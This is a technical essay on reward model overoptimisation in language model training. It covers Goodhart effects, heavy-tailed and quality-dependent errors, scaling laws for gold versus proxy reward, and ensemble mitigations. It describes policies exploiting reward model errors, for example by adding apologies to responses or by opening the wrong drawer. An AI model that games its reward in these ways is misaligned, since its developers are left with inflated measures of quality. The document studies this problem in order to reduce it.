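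Suppose the gold reward of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.75. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of 1.25, and its correlation with the gold reward is $1/\sqrt{1+0.75^2} = 0.8$. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 responses has a proxy reward about 3.1 above the mean. Its gold reward is on average only $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.0$ above the mean, and the remaining 1.1 is error.

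Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal, independent errors. If the error averages zero and the gold reward averages μ, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=u] = \mu + (u-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

The fraction is 0.64 here, so the gold reward rises by 64% of any gain in the proxy. With N = 10,000, the proxy reward is 4.8 above average and the gold reward is 3.1 above. The gap has grown from 1.1 to 1.7, but the gold reward has also risen and would keep rising as N increased. Gao and colleagues call this gap regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who trusted the proxy would overestimate the gold reward, but would have no reason to stop optimising.

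Some reward-model errors don't cause overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-N sampling with it can't lower the true reward. Whether errors do harm depends on how they relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, meaning that $e^{tx}\,P(\text{error}>x)$ goes to infinity with x for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, without becoming better than it.

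Suppose the error exceeds x with probability $x^{-3}$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that makes such errors occur once in 100 responses raises the average error by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead makes errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses, the average error still rises by more than 10, and the divergence is only 0.0003. Nearly all the policy's responses are the same as before, so the gold reward hardly changes. With an exponential tail, where the error exceeds x with probability $e^{-x}$, either change would require a divergence of about 10.

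For errors that are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty β goes to zero, provided that the gold reward itself has no upper limit. A short argument shows why. The best policy weights each response by

$$e^{(\text{gold}+\text{error})/\beta} = e^{\text{gold}/\beta}\; e^{\text{error}/\beta}.$$

If the gold reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of gold reward. At a given β, the policy therefore earns as much gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model, but at a higher KL divergence (56% higher in the normal example). If the error is heavy-tailed, the second factor has an infinite average and no best policy exists.

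Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens found none that would raise a policy's average score much. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors in them, and they searched a tiny part of the space of possible strings.

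### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed, independence would imply that the gold reward never falls, yet it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on the gold reward. They illustrate this with a reward model that judges very good and very bad responses perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones. The gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Where it lies between −1 and 1, the reward model adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and elsewhere it adds nothing. Suppose we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold:

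| Threshold for the proxy reward | Average gold reward of the responses kept |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.77 |

A threshold of 1 admits many good responses. Few responses have a gold reward above 4, so at that threshold nearly all the responses that pass are mediocre ones with large errors. The gold reward therefore falls by more than half from its peak, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward goes to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because mediocre responses with a gold reward close to 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. Their main point still holds, since the gold reward would rise without limit if the errors were independent of it.

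*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if the gold reward is bounded and certain other conditions hold, the gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. In the example above, the gold reward is unbounded and has two turning points.

These errors often have a recognisable cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An optimiser can trigger this error consistently by adding apologies, so the error doesn't average out over responses as noise would.

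### Low average error, high regret

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 9,999 in 10,000 responses have a gold reward of 0.5, which the reward model gets exactly right. The remaining one deserves 0 but scores 1. The average error is 0.0001, and only one held-out comparison in 5,000 would include the bad response. The exact KL-regularised policy then behaves as follows:

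| β | Share of bad responses | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

Making the bad response rarer would reduce the average error further, but a slightly smaller β would undo the benefit. The earlier regret bound for a short menu of responses avoided this problem because it weighted the error on every available response equally, whereas an average over the training distribution gives rare responses almost no weight.

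Luo, Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in robots. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores images of each attempt. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

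The formula for the KL-regularised policy explains this. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Most failures on the drawer task achieved little and scored low, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced them. Luo, Xu and colleagues then used this rule to predict results on a block-stacking task before training. The rule predicted that stacking the wrong block would become more common in one of three arrangements of the blocks. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two. This is unusually good evidence for a theory of overoptimisation, because the prediction came first. It also shows that a specific failure can become more common even as the success rate rises.

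### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Average error can also make a reward model look worse than it is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, in which each step makes responses with above-average scores more likely. If a bad response already scores below the policy's average, getting its exact score wrong usually does no harm, because training makes it less likely anyway.

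Errors can even help when a good but imperfect response would distract the policy. In the simplest version of their model, the rate at which training favours a response is

$$\text{its probability} \times \text{(its reward} - \text{the average reward)}.$$

Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The rate at which training reinforces a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.0018 for the best response and 0.16 for the mediocre one, so training on the gold reward initially favours the mediocre response 89 times as strongly. Once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and progress stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre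 response at −1 would avoid this stall. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

They also prove that errors on rare responses have little effect when the length of training is fixed, but the probability that counts as rare shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This is consistent with the example of the one bad response in 10,000, because the table above shows the final optimum, which a short training run may never approach. Rare errors are therefore mainly a danger when optimisation is strong.

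Shang and colleagues used these results to define a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, adjusted or not, is therefore a weak predictor of how a reward model will perform under optimisation.

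### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues' experiments from 2022 gave overoptimisation its standard form. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy. They then plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence K. The fitted curves are

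$$\text{best-of-}N:\quad a\sqrt K - bK, \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\quad \sqrt K\,\big(a - b\log\sqrt K\big),$$

with different values of a and b for each method and proxy. For best-of-N sampling, $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$. The first curve peaks at $\sqrt K = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$, and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The second returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak's divergence.

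Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using N up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. In their interpretation, normal, independent errors lower a but leave b at zero, because the gold reward would still grow roughly as $\sqrt K$, only more slowly than the proxy. They attribute most of the b term, which makes the gold reward fall, to responses unlike the training data, but fitting the curves doesn't test this explanation.

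Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward, and both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a good measure for comparing the two methods. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

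More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b change with n. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, but four times as much data gave substantially better results. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, but the evidence for this was weak.

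Collecting fresh comparisons during optimisation should help too. If developers retrain the reward model j times at equal distances in $\sqrt K$, and a and b stay the same each time, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $b\sqrt K\log j$. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

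The same rise and fall occurs in models other than GPT-3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the law for n that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. With n comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows as

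$$\sqrt{\min\{\log n,\; K\}}.$$

Their theoretical model contains a large set of possible responses. Each has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. For any method of using the comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that

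$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the KL budget. For any function f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Taking f to be t times the reward's distance above μ, and using the formula for a normal distribution, gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

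The best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, makes the right side $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second bound uses only the data. Comparing n pairs involves at most 2n different responses. The data give no information about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average reward of μ. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant response among those compared. About 2pn of them are relevant, and the largest of m independent normal rewards is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A slightly more careful count gives 1 + 2pn in place of m. The bound also holds for noisy labels, which can only make the best response harder to find.

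To show that the bound is nearly tight, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses and compare every pair. This ranks all the responses, so a policy can draw about $e^K$ relevant ones at random and return the best. When K and the amount of relevant data are large, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2n})\}}$. The logarithm of $\sqrt n$ is half that of n, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

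With p = 0.01 and σ = 1, the upper bound for 100,000 comparisons is 3.9, reached at a KL budget of 7.6. With a million comparisons, the bound rises to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pn), and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. But their theorem doesn't imply that gold reward will fall. The proxy in their construction scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so its average score under any policy equals the average gold reward. With such a proxy, increasing the KL budget eventually stops raising gold reward, but never lowers it. Gold reward falls only if the proxy overrates responses that the comparisons provide little information about.

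Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a related selection model. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises an imperfect objective over a large set of outcomes is very likely to produce a catastrophic result. The proof uses a lower bound on how much information the imperfect objective must contain about the true one, whereas Aouad and colleagues bound the gain that a given amount of data allows.

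### Does the law fit?

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The training data had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They increased n from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the experiment measures the value of more varied prompts rather than more comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, using best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192 or the equivalent reweighting of the same responses. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(n) to these peaks. The table gives the share of variance each fit explains ($R^2$) in four of the ten settings.

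| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | log n | $\sqrt n$ | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $n$ or $\sqrt n$, but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log n}$ from $\log n$. For the 0.6B proxy, the difference between those two was not statistically significant in any setting, and $\log n$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted better.

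The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log n}$ rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4, over this 500-fold range of n. After a and b are adjusted, the curve for log n differs from the one for $\sqrt{\log n}$ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

Aouad and colleagues did not test the kind of curve that regression theory predicts, in which the error falls as a power of n and the gold reward approaches a ceiling. Suppose the reward model's squared error, relative to the variance of the gold reward, is 3 at n = 600 and falls as $n^{-2/7}$. That is the rate on a ten-dimensional surface with s = 2. The normal example at the start of this section then gives the gain for best-of-100 sampling, and we can draw a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log n}$ through its endpoints:

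| n | Correlation of proxy and gold | Gain with the power law | Gain with $a+b\sqrt{\log n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4,800 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 38,400 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 300,000 | 0.81 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

The calculation uses an invented initial error, but it shows that data closely fitting $\sqrt{\log n}$ could also follow a power law whose exponent depends on dimension. Distinguishing the two would require a much wider range of n or independent evidence about the ceiling.

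### Where dimension could come back in

Aouad and colleagues' law does not include the dimension of the data. Their model gives every response an independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Rates on manifolds depend on the opposite assumption, that nearby inputs have similar rewards. The experiment contradicts independence, because the proxies found better responses to 128 new prompts even though no comparison had included those responses. If the rewards had been independent, the gain would have been zero.

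No published theorem seems to combine the two approaches, so what follows is inference. Suppose the responses lie on a d-dimensional surface about 1 unit across, the reward is nearly constant over distances below ℓ, and it is unrelated at larger distances. The surface then contains about $\ell^{-d}$ cells, each with its own independent reward. One well-judged response reveals the reward of its whole cell, and there are only $\ell^{-d}$ rewards to choose from. Leaving out p, the bound becomes roughly

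$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log n,\ d\log(1/\ell)\}}.$$

With ℓ = 0.25, there are 16 cells when d = 2 and about a million when d = 10. In two dimensions, a few dozen comparisons could cover every cell, and the gain would stop growing at no more than 2.4σ. Further comparisons would only reduce the errors in cells already covered, at the power-law rate. In ten dimensions, 300,000 comparisons would not cover every cell, and growth like $\sqrt{\log n}$ could continue up to about 5.3σ. On this view, the dimension determines when the logarithmic growth ends, not how fast it is. A higher dimension also allows more distinct responses, so the best one is better, but finding it takes more data and a larger KL budget.

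This argument assumes that the comparisons are spread over the surface and link its cells, and that optimisation stays on the surface. If the reward depends on only k features, and the reward model has learned which ones, k should replace d. If optimisation leaves the surface, the proxy's scores are arbitrary, and optimising them can make the gold reward fall. The bound does not predict when that happens.

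It isn't clear whether anyone has varied the intrinsic dimension and measured where the gold reward peaks. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. varied the number of comparisons and the size of the models. Pope et al. varied the dimension of images, but didn't optimise anything against the networks they trained. The link between dimension and overoptimisation therefore rests on theory.

### A failure to generalise, or the wrong objective?

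Lambert sees overoptimisation as successfully optimising the wrong objective. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) instead treats it as overfitting, a risk for any model learned from data.

Gao and colleagues' experiments favour the survey's view. The gold model supplied every label without noise, so the labels reflected exactly the right objective, yet the gold reward still fell. More data reduced the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) report in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising against one reward model may not raise the score from another trained on the same data. If both had learned the same wrong objective, a policy that did better on one should have done better on the other, so the comparisons were evidently consistent with several different rewards.

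But Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want, which more comparisons can't reduce. Experiments with a gold model set this mismatch to zero, so they can't measure its effect in practice. In the normal example, suppose the judges' bias has a variance of 0.25. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model's correlation with what people want can't exceed 0.89, and best-of-100 sampling gains at most 2.2 instead of 2.5.

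The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that overoptimisation can appear before training has gone through the data once, and takes this as a sign that overoptimisation is intrinsic to learning from preferences. This early appearance is evidence against an explanation based on memorising repeated examples, but not against extrapolation error, which can also arise on a first pass.

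### Using disagreement between reward models

If several reward functions fit the comparisons, training several reward models should show where those functions differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N sampling, the last two methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when 25% of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the last two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

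Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead used one network with three linear heads and took the lowest of the three scores. Measured against a larger gold model, this did about as well as three separate reward models, with much less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later variants, including one that averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions.

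An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If m reward models have errors with variance v and every two errors have a correlation of c, the average score has an error variance of

$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{m}\right).$$

With the errors from the first example and c = 0.5, averaging three reward models raises the gain from best-of-100 sampling from 2.0 to 2.1, and averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 2.2. If the errors were independent, the gain would be 2.3 with three models and 2.5 with infinitely many.

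Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when only their fine-tuning differed. This is probably because reward models built on the same pretrained network start with the same slopes in the directions that the comparisons leave unconstrained, so they can make the same errors there. But even separately pretrained members shared some errors, and policies still exploited those errors.
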